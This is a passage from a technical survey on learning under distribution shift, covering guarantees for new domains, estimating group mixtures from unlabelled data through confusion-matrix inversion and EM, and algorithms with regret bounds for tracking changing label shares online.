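The guarantee is informative when the training hospitals vary enough to rule out most classifiers. If the hospitals are all identical, they don't rule out classifiers that fail badly elsewhere, and the guarantee becomes uninformative. A learner can't reasonably be expected to do better, because the training data give no reason to prefer one remaining classifier over another.

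Keeping this promise takes, up to logarithms, on the order of

τ/(τ − s)² · k · (d + log(1/δ))

training examples. With s = 5%, τ = 10%, d = 100 and k = 100, this is about 400,000, ignoring the term for δ. Multi-distribution learning needs only order d + k examples at fixed accuracy, but its output may be a randomised predictor outside the class, which need not do as well as the benchmark on a new domain. In the hard cases for the new problem, only one classifier survives, and the learner has to identify it exactly. The cheaper rate returns when τ > 2s and the class contains the majority vote of any of its members.

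Another way to remove the factor k is to let the benchmark set include every classifier that stays within τ on all but a share γ of the training domains. The factor then becomes 1/γ, so γ = 5% needs about 80,000 examples in the same case, whether there are 100 training domains or 1,000. The learner can sample a few domains at random, because a classifier that fails on more than 5% of the training domains will probably fail on at least one in the sample. To detect a failure on only one domain, the learner would need data from all of them.

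The concession may harm the people the method should serve. If a classifier is allowed to fail at the only rural clinic among 100 hospitals, the larger benchmark set can include classifiers that fail at every rural clinic. The guarantee then allows the learner to fail there too. Dwork and colleagues recommend the relaxation when some training domains may be anomalous, but the learner cannot tell from the data alone whether an unusual hospital is an anomaly or the best available evidence about the new domain.

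When the domains are random draws, the relaxation reduces the total number of labelled examples needed from order kd, in the 2025 result, to order d, up to logarithmic factors and for constant accuracy. The number of domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, and the share of bad domains rises by up to γ.

In the worst case, collecting labelled patients from the new clinic does not reduce the number of examples needed from the training hospitals until the clinic's own sample reaches order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 5%, that is about 40,000 patients, which is enough to train a classifier without the other hospitals.

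## Estimating the current group mixture from unlabelled data

Prediction at a new clinic is much easier when its patients are a mixture of known groups than when nothing is assumed about them. A developer can estimate the mixture from unlabelled patients, often from a few hundred, and then use it to correct the predictor without retraining.

### Inverting a confusion matrix

Suppose a developer has a detector that guesses which group an input came from. It makes mistakes, but the developer has measured how often, using labelled examples kept out of its training. It outputs A on 90% of inputs from A and on 20% of inputs from B. If A's current share is a, the detector outputs A on a share 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) of all new inputs. If that share turns out to be 55%, then

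a = (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5.

With k groups, let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry C_ig is the probability that the detector outputs i on an input from group g. Let s_i be the share of new inputs on which it outputs i. Averaging over the groups gives s_i = Σ_g C_ig λ_g, or s = Cλ, so

λ = C⁻¹ s.

Lipton and colleagues derive this for label shift, with the classifier itself as the detector, and call it black-box shift estimation. The method relies on C, measured on old data, still holding for new data. It does because the classifier's output depends only on the input, and the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In their pneumonia example, a classifier that used to flag 0.1% of patients now flags 5%, and this method can estimate the current prevalence, which the example leaves open. If the classifier flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of the others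 (invented rates that fit the old figures), the current prevalence is about 8.3%.

The derivation doesn't require the groups to be classes, so it also applies to groups such as hospitals or age bands. The training examples must carry group labels, every group in the new data must occur in training, the distribution of inputs within each group must stay the same, and C must be invertible. The derivation doesn't use the labels y, so the estimated shares stay correct even if the labelling rule within a group changes, although the predictor may no longer be accurate.

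### How precise the estimate is

With 100 new inputs, the observed 55% has a standard error of about 0.05. Dividing by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 gives a standard error of about 0.07 for the estimate of A's share. For a weaker detector, which outputs A on 60% of A and 40% of B, the divisor is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the standard error is about 0.25. The weaker detector needs about 1,240 inputs to match the standard error of the better detector with 100.

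Errors in C also affect the estimate. If the developer measured the 90% and the 20% on 100 labelled examples each, these errors contribute a standard error of about 0.04 when the groups have equal shares, and more unlabelled inputs do not reduce it.

Even a single input gives an unbiased estimate, as Baby and colleagues note, but it is very noisy. In the example, the estimate of A's share is 114% if the detector outputs A and −29% if it outputs B. To track a changing mixture, algorithms average such estimates over time (see Tracking a mixture that keeps changing).

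Lipton and colleagues bound the error for the ratios w_g = λ_g/π_g, where π_g is group g's share of the training data. With n labelled examples and m unlabelled inputs, they prove that with high probability

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (constant / σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

Here σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix with entries C_ig π_g, and it is zero when C is not invertible. Even for a perfect detector, σ equals the smallest training share, so rare groups make the bound weak. They advise balancing the groups in training if the future mixture is unknown, and preferring the detector with the largest σ.

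For two classes, *Minimax optimal approaches to the label shift problem in non-parametric settings* (2020) proves a lower bound on the excess risk of any classifier built from labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs. Reweighting by ratios estimated in this way achieves the same rate. Better estimators can therefore improve the constants, which may still matter a great deal at realistic sample sizes.

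### When the inputs do not determine the mixture

If two groups have the same distribution of inputs, no method can separate their shares. More generally, *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the shares can be identified only if the groups' distributions are linearly independent. For example, if inputs from a third group are distributed like an even mixture of groups A and B, then data from the third group alone look the same as data that are half A and half B.

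A detector can also fail to separate groups that do differ. Lipton and colleagues state that C is invertible if, for every group, the detector outputs that group more often on its own inputs than on any other group's. This is true for two or three groups, but it can fail for four:

| Output | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
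| 3 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 30% | 10% | 40% |

Each group is the most likely source of its own output, but an even mixture of groups 1 and 2 produces each output 25% of the time, and so does an even mixture of groups 3 and 4. Because these two mixtures produce the same output frequencies, C is not invertible. C is always invertible if the detector is right more than half the time on every group.

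When C is not invertible, Lipton and colleagues suggest using the detector's probabilities instead of its single best guess, or merging groups. Merging is exact only if the detector behaves identically on the groups being merged. Otherwise, its error rates on the combined group depend on the proportions of the original groups within it, which may also change.

### Maximum likelihood and its need for calibration

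A single best guess treats an input that is 51% likely to come from A like one that is 99% likely. Maximum likelihood uses the probabilities themselves. Let p(g|x) be the probability that a classifier trained at shares π gives to group g. By Bayes' rule, the density of x in group g is proportional to p(g|x)/π_g, with the same factor for every group. The log-likelihood of the new inputs under mixture λ is therefore, up to a constant,

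Σ_i log Σ_g λ_g p(g|x_i) / π_g.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed in 2002 to maximise it by expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from λ = π and alternates two steps.

1. For each input, multiply every p(g|x) by λ_g/π_g and rescale so that the results sum to one.
2. Set each λ_g to the average of these corrected probabilities over all new inputs.

Suppose the training shares were equal and the 90%/20% detector now outputs A on 76% of inputs. The probability of A is then 82% when the detector outputs A and 11% when it outputs B. Averaging these probabilities over the inputs gives an estimated share of 65%, which is still too close to the training share of 50%. Recomputing the probabilities with the new estimate and averaging again gives 72%, then 76%, and eventually 80%, the same answer as inverting C. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label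 Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that the log-likelihood is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum.

However, EM estimates the shares wrongly if the detector's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the same detector is overconfident and always assigns 99% probability to either A or B. If A's true share is 10%, the detector favours A on 27% of inputs, and EM settles at 26.5% because it assumes the detector is almost always right. More unlabelled data would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Inverting C gives the correct 10% because it uses the detector's measured error rates.

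Garg and colleagues prove that the likelihood estimate converges to the true mixture if C, computed from the classifier's probabilities, is invertible and the classifier is canonically calibrated. Canonical calibration means that among all training-distribution inputs given the same list of probabilities, the groups' actual shares equal that list. Calibrating each group's probability separately is not enough. Their error bound has one term that shrinks like 1/√m and another proportional to the calibration error, which only labelled data can reduce.

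A common remedy for miscalibration divides the network's raw scores by a constant and adds a correction for each class, fitting both on held-out labelled data. Calibration alone is not enough if the classifier is uninformative. For example, a classifier that returns the training shares for every input is perfectly calibrated, but it makes the likelihood the same for every λ.

In experiments by Garg and colleagues on simulated data and two datasets of small images, maximum likelihood with this remedy had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than matrix inversion. The advantage disappeared when they replaced the classifier's probabilities with coarse ones computed from its confusion matrix. It therefore came from the finer probabilities, not from maximising a likelihood.

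The gain from using exact probabilities also depends on the mixture. In the simulation, the two groups are normally distributed around 1 and −1 with standard deviation 1. When the groups have equal shares, using exact probabilities instead of a detector that checks whether x is above zero reduces the large-sample variance by only about 15%. When one group's share is 1%, it reduces the variance by a factor of almost five. Most inputs on the rare group's side of zero then come from the common group, so only extreme values are good evidence for the rare one. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still ranks calibrated likelihood best among the established methods.

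Regularised versions pull the estimate towards a prior guess. RLLS, a variant of matrix inversion, penalises ratios λ_g/π_g that are far from 1. The likelihood method can use a prior distribution over λ to similar effect. Pulling an estimate halfway back to the training shares would halve the weak detector's standard error from 0.25 to about 0.12. But if A's share has fallen from 90% to 50%, the estimate would average 70%. Regularisation is therefore most useful when data are few and large shifts are unlikely.

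### Correcting the predictor

EM's first step also corrects the predictor. The probability of group g at input x is proportional to its share times its density at x, and only the share has changed. With estimated new shares λ, the corrected probability is

p_new(g|x) = (λ_g/π_g) p(g|x) / Σ_j (λ_j/π_j) p(j|x).

Under label shift, this is the corrected classifier. In the earlier clinic example, it raises a coughing patient's probability of pneumonia from 0.9% to 32%. A large ratio also magnifies errors. If the classifier had reported half the correct probability, about 0.45%, the corrected figure would have been 19%.

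For groups in general, the learner uses the corrected probabilities to average the group predictors:

f(x) = Σ_g p_new(g|x) h_g(x).

This is the distribution-weighted rule with z set to the estimated mixture. When the groups share a labelling rule, one fixed z already works for every mixture (see Combining one predictor per group so that it works for every mixture), so estimation helps most when their rules differ. An example is the word that is an insult in one community and a greeting in another. The learner can use other messages to estimate how much text comes from each community. If both use the word equally often and the first supplies 80% of the text, the word is an insult 80% of the time. A learner that always predicts an insult is wrong about the other 20% of uses, and no predictor that sees only the word can do better.

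*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) defines a group for each combination of class and some other attribute, estimates the groups' shares by EM, corrects the predicted probabilities for those shares and sums them over the attribute. In the coloured digits example from the previous section, shape is right 75% of the time and the link between colour and class reverses in the test data. Suppose red usually went with the digits 5–9 in training, and that classes and colours are balanced. In the test data, 30% of red images look like 5–9, so their true share among red images is (0.30 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 10%. The learner can therefore predict 0–4 for red images and be right 90% of the time, while a predictor that ignores colour is right 75% of the time.

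Sun and colleagues find this pattern on coloured digits and chest X-rays. Their adapted models do better than invariant ones when the attribute and the class are strongly correlated in either direction. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the invariant methods do not use unlabelled test data. The approach also needs attribute labels in training.

An alternative is to retrain with each example weighted by λ_g/π_g. Weights estimated by matrix inversion can be negative, which would make training favour errors on those examples, so Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. Garg and colleagues warn that weighting may work poorly for large neural networks. Correcting the probabilities avoids retraining, and Baby and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the resulting excess loss is at most proportional to the error in the estimated shares.

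If the mixture has not changed, correction only adds noise. Lipton and colleagues therefore propose first testing whether the detector's output shares on the current data differ from those on the training data. When C is invertible and only the mixture can change, the shares differ if and only if the mixture has changed.

### When a group changes or a new one appears

Suppose new equipment makes the detector output A on 30% of inputs from B instead of 20%. If all the new data come from B, the estimated share of A is 0.1/0.7, or 14%, instead of zero. If the weaker detector's rate on B also rises by ten points, from 40% to 50%, its estimate is 50%. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves that, in general, for two groups, drift of size δ moves the estimated share by at most δ divided by the distance between the groups. A weak detector thus magnifies drift as much as noise, but a larger sample reduces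 only the noise.

A new group causes a similar error. Suppose 8% of inputs come from A, 72% from B and 20% from a new group, and the detector always outputs A on the new group. It then outputs A on 41.6% of all inputs, and the estimated share of A is 31% instead of 8%.

Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that the likelihood estimate tolerates small contamination. If a share λ_0 of inputs comes from any other distribution and the classifier's probabilities are correct, the squared error in the known groups' relative shares is at most a constant times

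λ_0 + k log(m/k) / m.

With two groups and 1,000 inputs, the second term is about 1.2%, so contamination well below that hardly changes the bound. But the constants are very large. The proof multiplies λ_0 by 150, which makes the bound uninformative at 1% contamination. Even without contamination, the bound becomes informative only after about 70 million inputs. Lecestre presents the result as support for an observation by Saerens and co-authors that EM is more robust than inverting the confusion matrix. The support is only partial, because he proves no corresponding lower bound for matrix inversion, and the two estimates coincide for a calibrated detector with two possible outputs.

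The detector's outputs alone rarely reveal such problems, because any output share between 20% and 90% corresponds to some mixture of A and B. Only a share outside that range indicates a problem. A second detector provides a check. Suppose it outputs A on 80% of A, 10% of B and 30% of the unknown group. If A's share were really 31%, it would output A on about 32% of inputs, but it does so on only 20%, so no mixture of A and B fits both detectors.

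Lipton and colleagues propose a more general version of this check. It reweights the training examples by the estimated ratios and compares their average features with those of the new inputs, using a kernel test that can cover many features at once. If only the mixture has changed, the difference should be no larger than sampling error.

None of these tests can detect certain changes. If a tenth of B's patients begin to look exactly like A's, the new inputs still match a mixture of the old groups, but its proportions differ from the true ones. A new labelling rule does not change the inputs. Detecting these changes requires labels from the new data. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate tests for changes in the labels, in the features and in the relation between them, which help a developer decide whether to correct a predictor or retrain it.

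## Tracking a mixture that keeps changing

A few hundred unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate a mixture well if it stays fixed while they arrive, but it often changes. A clinic that averages over the last six months gets a precise estimate of an outdated mixture, while using only today's patients gives a current but very noisy estimate. The best compromise between these two errors determines how low a learner's regret can be.

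Most research on this problem concerns online label shift, where the groups are classes. After training, the learner receives one or a few inputs per round and never sees their labels.

### Noise against lag

The confusion-matrix estimate of λ_t from a single round is unbiased but very noisy. If each estimate has an error of order 1, averaging the estimates from the last w rounds reduces the noise to order 1/√w.

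The average also lags behind the current mixture. Even without noise, it would equal the average mixture over those w rounds, which differs from λ_t by at most the total change since the window began. Each change contributes to the lag in at most w rounds, so the total lag over all T rounds is at most wV_T, or wV_T/T per round on average.

A longer window reduces the noise and increases the lag. Ignoring constants, the two are equal when

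1/√w = wV_T/T, which gives w = (T/V_T)^(2/3).

The average error in the shares is then of order (V_T/T)^(1/3). Because the excess risk is at most proportional to this error, the dynamic regret over T rounds is of order

T · (V_T/T)^(1/3) = T^(2/3) V_T^(1/3).

With T = 1,000 and V_T = 1, the best window is 100 rounds. Noise and lag are both 0.1, so with constants set to one the average excess risk is about 0.1. With V_T = 8, the best window shrinks to 25 rounds and the average excess is about 0.2, so eight times as much change only doubles the excess. For the same reason, the excess falls slowly as T grows. If V_T stays at 1, halving the excess from 0.1 to 0.05 takes 8,000 rounds.

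A weak detector makes each estimate noisier, so it needs a longer window. If σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix C, the noise is of order 1/(σ√w), and by the same calculation the regret scales as σ^(−2/3). For the two detectors in the previous section, σ is about 0.69 and 0.2, so the weaker one has about 2.3 times the regret of the stronger one.

### Why no learner can do better

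Baby and colleagues prove that, for some loss functions, every learner has worst-case regret of at least order

max{ T^(2/3) V_T^(1/3), √T }.

Their proof adapts an argument of Besbes and colleagues. In a small example of how it works, 1,000 rounds are split into ten blocks of 100. At the start of each block, a fair coin sets class A's share to either 47.5% or 52.5%, and class B makes up the rest. The total variation is at most 0.9, because each of the nine boundaries adds at most 0.1. Even with a perfect detector, the share of A among 100 inputs has a standard error of five points, which equals the difference between the two possible shares. The learner therefore cannot reliably tell which mixture it faces, even at the end of a block, and what it has learned by then doesn't help with the next block, whose mixture is set by a new coin toss.

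In general, blocks of length w allow a hidden shift of order 1/√w. There are T/w blocks, so the total variation is of order T/w^(3/2). Setting this equal to V_T gives w = (T/V_T)^(2/3), the same window as before, and a regret of order T/√w. The √T term covers the case where the mixture hardly moves, since a learner must discover even a constant mixture.

### A fixed reweighting as the first target

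*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses the identity R_λ(f) = Σ_g λ_g R_g(f). The learner measures a classifier's error rate on each class once, using held-out labelled data, and weights these rates by the estimate of λ_t. This gives an unbiased estimate of any classifier's current error rate without new labels, so the learner can use standard online algorithms as if it observed its losses.

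They consider only reweightings of the initial classifier. Each corrects the class probabilities as in the previous section, with weights p in place of the new shares, and predicts the most probable class. One algorithm sets p to the average of all past estimates of the class shares. The other, online gradient descent, moves p a small step after each round in the direction that reduces the estimated error.

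Both algorithms have static regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against the best fixed reweighting in hindsight. The averaging algorithm requires the best weights for any mixture to be that mixture's own shares, which is true if the initial classifier's probabilities are exact. Gradient descent requires the error rate to be convex in p, and the only evidence for this is that it looked approximately convex in experiments.

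They also tried a fixed window, for which they gave no guarantee. The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and ran for 100,000 rounds with one image per round. One mixture was 55% dogs and 5% each of the other classes, and the other was 55% cats. In the table, V_T and the suggested window come from the formula above with constants set to one, and the error rates come from the experiment.

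| How the mixture moves | V_T | Suggested window | Error, w = 100 | Error, w = 1,000 | Error, w = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from dogs to cats | 1 | 2,200 | 10.19% | 9.52% | 9.53% |
| Switch every 10,000 rounds | 9 | 500 | 8.46% | 7.84% | 10.83% |
| Switch every 1,000 rounds | 99 | 100 | 8.85% | 11.16% | 10.26% |
| Switch every 100 rounds | 999 | 22 | 12.15% | 10.25% | 10.26% |

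The error is about 11.6% in every row without adaptation and about 10.2% with the best fixed reweighting. In the first three rows, the lowest error occurs at or next to the suggested window. In the last row, no tested window is short enough, and a window of 100 rounds is worse than no adaptation. Just after each switch, that window contains only images from the old mixture, so the classifier is adjusted towards cats when dogs have become more common. Much longer windows average over many switches and do about as well as the best fixed reweighting.

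In these four tests, the two algorithms with guarantees never did much worse than the best fixed reweighting, but they never came close to the 7.84% achieved by a well-chosen window. Choosing that window requires knowing V_T, which depends on shares the learner never observes.

### Running many step sizes in parallel

Bai and colleagues made dynamic regret the target and removed the need to know V_T. Their learner updates the parameters of the model itself, using the estimated risk

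R̂_t(f) = Σ_g λ̂_{t,g} R̂_g(f),

where R̂_g(f) is the average loss on the stored labelled examples of class g. The estimated shares can be negative, so this function may not be convex even when the loss is. Its expected value is the true risk, however, which is convex whenever the loss is convex in the parameters. Gradient descent works with unbiased estimates of the gradient, so that is enough. Logistic regression satisfies the condition, as does training only the last layer of a neural network.

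The step size η now plays the role of the window. With a larger η, the learner discounts past data faster but also responds more to noise. We can find the best step size by comparing the learner with a sequence of models that changes only every Δ rounds.

1. Noise in the gradients costs order ηT in total.
2. Catching up with each new model costs order 1/η, or T/(ηΔ) in total.
3. Each model in the sequence goes out of date within its block, which costs at most order ΔV_T in total.

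The best Δ makes the last two terms equal, at order √(TV_T/η). Setting this equal to ηT gives η = (V_T/T)^(1/3) and a regret of order T^(2/3)V_T^(1/3), the same rate as for the window. In the numerical example, the best step sizes are 0.1 for V_T = 1 and 0.2 for V_T = 8.

Since V_T is unknown, the algorithm ATLAS runs several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before. Seven copies are enough for a thousand rounds. ATLAS outputs a weighted average of the copies' parameters. It sets the weights with Hedge, the update from group DRO, which here raises the weights of copies with low estimated risk. ATLAS achieves the optimal rate without knowing V_T. Its comparator is the model in the class with the lowest true risk on each round's mixture.

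A second algorithm, ATLAS-ADA, exploits recurring patterns such as seasons. Before each round it forms a hint, which is a guess at the coming risk function, and takes an extra step towards the hint's minimum. Its regret is of order

(V_T G_T T)^(1/3),

where G_T adds up the squared differences between the gradients of the estimated risk and those of the hint. G_T is at most of order T, which gives the old rate, and a good hint makes it smaller.

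But even a perfect forecast of the mixture does not make G_T zero, because the estimated risk is noisy. With n inputs per round, that noise alone contributes order T/n to G_T, so the hint can reduce the bound by a factor of at most about n^(1/3). This factor is about 4.6 for 100 inputs per round, and with a single input there is no reduction. The faster rate therefore needs large batches as well as a regular pattern.

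Bai and colleagues tested these algorithms with logistic regression on synthetic data, over 10,000 rounds of 100 inputs each. When the mixture switched back and forth at regular intervals, the initial model had 7.87% error, gradient descent with a single step size 6.17%, ATLAS 4.27%, and ATLAS-ADA with a periodic hint 3.39%. A hint based on the current round's unlabelled inputs gave slightly lower error, 3.33%, although the theorem requires the hint to be independent of those inputs. Slow, steady drift is an easier case, and there the simple average of all past estimates had lower error than ATLAS (4.70% against 5.44%), even though ATLAS has the better worst-case guarantee.

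### Tracking the shares instead of the loss

Requiring the loss to be convex in the model's parameters rules out decision trees and neural networks with all layers trained. Baby and colleagues avoid this requirement by separating classification from tracking the mixture. Their learner repeats three steps.

1. Predict the current shares λ̂_t from the noisy estimates of earlier rounds.
2. Reweight the initial classifier's probabilities by λ̂_{t,g}/π_g and classify the new inputs.
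3. Compute a noisy estimate of the shares from the new inputs and pass it to the tracker.

Only the tracker learns after deployment. It solves a squared-error regression problem, which is convex regardless of the classifier. The initial classifier can be any black box that outputs class probabilities.

One suitable tracker keeps running averages that began at different times and gives more weight to those that predict the recent estimates well. In a quiet period the long averages dominate. After a sudden change, the averages that began later take over. The window therefore adapts without any knowledge of V_T. Up to logarithms, the total squared error is of order T^(1/3)V_T^(2/3), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

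Σ_t ‖λ̂_t − λ_t‖ ≤ √(T · T^(1/3) V_T^(2/3)) = T^(2/3) V_T^(1/3).

With T = 1,000 and V_T = 1, the total squared error is about 10 and the total error is at most about 100, or 0.1 per round, as before.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the confusion matrix and the training shares exactly, that σ is not close to zero, and that the loss changes at most in proportion to changes in the weights. Baby and colleagues justify the first assumption by assuming that the number of rounds, T, is at most of order √N, where N is the number of labelled training examples, so 1,000 rounds would require about a million examples.

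They describe this assumption mainly as a simplification, and a rough calculation supports them. Measuring C on N examples gives an error of order 1/√N. This error shifts every round's estimate in the same way, so it adds regret of order T/√N. The condition keeps the added regret below a constant, but an N of at least order w is enough to keep it below the main term, T/√w. In the same case, that is about 100 examples, ignoring constants and the number of classes.

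The guarantees so far use different comparators, so methods with the same rate may not perform equally well. The last row is for a version with labels, described below.

| Algorithm | What the learner adjusts | Comparator | Order of regret | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Class weights | Best fixed reweighting of the initial classifier | √T | Error convex in the weights |
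| ATLAS | Model parameters | Best model in the class for each round | T^(2/3)V_T^(1/3) | Loss convex in the parameters |
| Baby and colleagues, no labels | Estimated shares | Initial classifier reweighted by the true shares | T^(2/3)V_T^(1/3) | Known confusion matrix |
| Baby and colleagues, labels | The whole classifier | Best classifier in the class for each round | T^(2/3)V_T^(1/3) + √T | Every class share bounded away from zero |

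### Low regret with high error

In the unlabelled version of Baby and colleagues, the regret bound covers only the loss from not knowing the mixture, because the comparator has to use the initial classifier too. Suppose that classifier is right on only 60% of the inputs from each of two classes, and that the classes always have equal shares, in training and afterwards. Reweighting by the true shares then changes nothing, so the comparator is wrong on 40% of inputs, and a learner with average regret close to zero can be wrong just as often.

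Their 2023 experiments measured both parts. Each run lasted 1,000 rounds with ten inputs per round. On CIFAR-10 with a mixture that switched at random, tracking reduced the initial classifier's error from 16% to 10%. Reweighting by the true shares would have reduced it to 5.4%, so tracking achieved a little over half of the possible gain, and the learner's average regret was 4.6 points. The best fixed reweighting had 12% error, and using the simple average of all past estimates gave 11%.

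When the mixture followed a sine wave instead, the tracker, the simple average and the best fixed reweighting all had 11% error, while using the true shares would have given 5.8%. The tracker's estimates of the shares had a mean squared error of 0.13, barely better than the simple average's 0.14. Under random switching, the errors were 0.17 and 0.27. A better dynamic regret rate therefore does not guarantee a visible advantage within 1,000 rounds.

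ATLAS did worse than the simple average here, with 13% error under both patterns. Baby and colleagues had deliberately set aside only a small number of labelled examples for adaptation, and methods that retrain the model depend more on those examples. With more labelled examples, ATLAS and the other earlier methods improved, while the tracker's error hardly changed.

The error of the comparator itself is the subject of later work. Wu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, keep the tracker but also improve the network's internal features during deployment. Every 100 rounds they train the network on the accumulated unlabelled images to recognise how far each one is rotated, a task that needs no class labels. They then retrain the last layer on the stored labelled data. Their bound on the average loss has two parts:

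average loss ≤ average loss of the updated classifier with the true shares + O( k^(1/6) (V_T/T)^(1/3) + k/√T ).

Better features reduce the first part but don't change the second. On CIFAR-10 with a sine-wave mixture, again with 1,000 rounds of ten inputs, they lowered the error from 12.02% to 7.45%. A fixed-window tracker improved just as much, from 11.9% to 7.33%, so in this test the features mattered far more than the choice of tracker. Part of the gain may come from repeated images, since the simulation draws 10,000 inputs from a test set of 10,000.

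The timing of the feature updates matters. Updating in every round gave 11.2% error, because ten images are too few for a useful update, and took 285 minutes instead of four. Waiting 500 rounds gave 11.7%. The order of steps within a round also matters, because the round's estimated loss is unbiased only if the model does not already depend on that round's inputs. The learner must therefore run the tracking step before it uses those inputs to update the features. Reversing the order raised the error in rounds with an update from 7.53% to 8.29%.

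Other recent methods keep the classifier frozen and estimate the shares differently. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) combines EM with a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over sets of shares, and has a version for streaming data. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) applies EM with an adaptive prior to CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. CLIP's training distribution is unknown, so the learner has no measured training shares π to use in the ratio λ_g/π_g. The guarantees above assume that π is known.

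### When labels arrive after each prediction

If the learner sees the labels after each round, it can retrain the whole classifier instead of only reweighting it. Baby and colleagues do this with weighted ERM. In round t, they weight an example of class y from an earlier round i by the ratio of the class's estimated shares in the two rounds, λ̂_{t,y}/λ̂_{i,y}, so an example from a class that has since doubled its share gets a weight of 2. This lets the learner keep using all past data as the mixture changes. The method requires every class to keep some minimum share in every round; otherwise the weights could become arbitrarily large.

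The comparator is now the best classifier in the class for each round. For a class of M classifiers, the regret is of order

T^(2/3) V_T^(1/3) + √(T log M),

up to logarithms, and Baby and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. The second term is the usual cost of learning a classifier from a limited sample. With T = 1,000, V_T = 1 and M = 1,000, the two terms are about 100 and 83, so learning the classifier costs nearly as much as following the mixture.

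Labels don't remove the first term. They make the estimates more accurate, as a perfect detector would, but a small batch of labels is still a noisy sample of the current shares, and the learner has to choose a classifier before it sees those labels.

Retraining from scratch in every round is expensive. Baby and colleagues therefore give a version that retrains only when it detects a substantial change in the shares, without losing the rate. In experiments they also tried a simpler method, which keeps training one model on class-balanced batches of past data and then reweights its output. It did about as well as weighted ERM and was 5 to 15 times faster, but it has no guarantee. All these methods store every labelled example they have seen. (Some guarantees with labels avoid V_T altogether by using a different comparator; see Low regret in every group when labels arrive afterwards.)

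### Following the inputs without naming the groups

When all groups share one labelling rule, a change in the mixture is a covariate shift, and the learner can adapt without knowing the groups. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*, retrain on the original labelled data in each round, weighting every example by the density ratio

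r_t(x) = (density of x in round t) / (density of x in training).

They assume that the ratio r_t(x) never exceeds some constant. This always holds for a mixture of the training groups, because r_t(x) is at most the largest λ_{t,g}/π_g. A group with 1% of the training data can still produce ratios of up to 100.

The comparator in each round is the model in the class with the lowest true risk for that round. It changes between rounds only if no model in the class fits the labelling rule everywhere, so that the best model depends on which inputs are common. If the class contained the true rule and training data were unlimited, the learner would not need to adapt.

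They bound the average excess risk by twice the average error in the estimated ratio, plus a term of order 1/√N up to logarithms, where N is the number of labelled training examples. To estimate the ratio, they use logistic regression to distinguish current inputs from training inputs. If both kinds are equally common, the odds that an input is current equal r_t(x). Each round provides too few inputs for this, so the learner runs several estimators that use different lengths of history and combines them, much as ATLAS combines step sizes.

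The estimators' dynamic regret is of order T^(1/3)V_T^(2/3), where V_T now adds up the changes in the input density. Dividing by T and taking the square root bounds the average error in the ratio, so the average excess risk is of order

(V_T/T)^(1/3) + 1/√N, up to logarithms.

The first term is the rate from label shift. For a mixture of fixed groups, the input density changes by no more than the weights do, so this V_T is at most the earlier one. However, the learner must estimate a whole function of the input instead of k shares. If its family of functions cannot represent the true ratio, more rounds will not remove the resulting error. The second term never shrinks during deployment because no new labels arrive.

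### Losses with curvature

The T^(2/3) rate assumes that the excess risk grows in proportion to the error in the shares. It grows more slowly if the initial classifier's probabilities are exact, the loss is cross-entropy and no share comes close to zero. The true shares then minimise the risk, so the risk is flat around them and the excess is proportional to the square of the error. The tracker's bound on total squared error therefore bounds the regret directly, at order T^(1/3)V_T^(2/3). With T = 1,000 and V_T = 1, that is about 10 instead of 100. The lower bound of Baby and colleagues still holds, because it applies to a loss chosen to lack this property.

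The best dynamic regret for curved losses in general is an active research question. Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama (2025), in *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses*, prove a bound of order

d · T^(1/3) P_T^(2/3)

up to logarithms, where d is here the number of parameters and P_T is the total distance that the comparator's parameters move. The best earlier bound had d^(10/3) in place of d, and the known lower bound has d^(1/3). With ten parameters, these factors are about 2,150, 10 and 2.2, so the new result closes most of the gap.

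Their learner keeps a probability distribution over parameter values instead of choosing a single value. After each round it shifts probability towards values with low loss, then mixes in a small fraction, 1/T, of the initial distribution. This keeps every value probable enough for the learner to return to it, so the learner can follow changes without knowing P_T in advance. But the method generally takes more computation than gradient descent.

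A common alternative is to look for low static regret on every interval of consecutive rounds, but optimal regret on every interval does not guarantee optimal dynamic regret, which is measured against a moving comparator. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) shows this with examples for both convex and curved losses. The paper fixes the problem by running the interval algorithm over a ball that contains the allowed set of parameters and adjusting the loss to match. The theorem of Baby and colleagues is unaffected, since it covers trackers with a proven bound on total squared error. But a developer who replaces the tracker needs that bound for the new one too, and a guarantee on every interval may not provide it.

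Srikanth and Aggarwal (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching Under Distribution Drift*, obtain the same exponents for neural networks without assuming convexity in the parameters. Their problem is generative modelling, in which a network learns to turn random noise into samples from a drifting distribution. The learner trains networks on stretches of history of different lengths and selects among them by recent performance. Its regret against the best network for each round is of order

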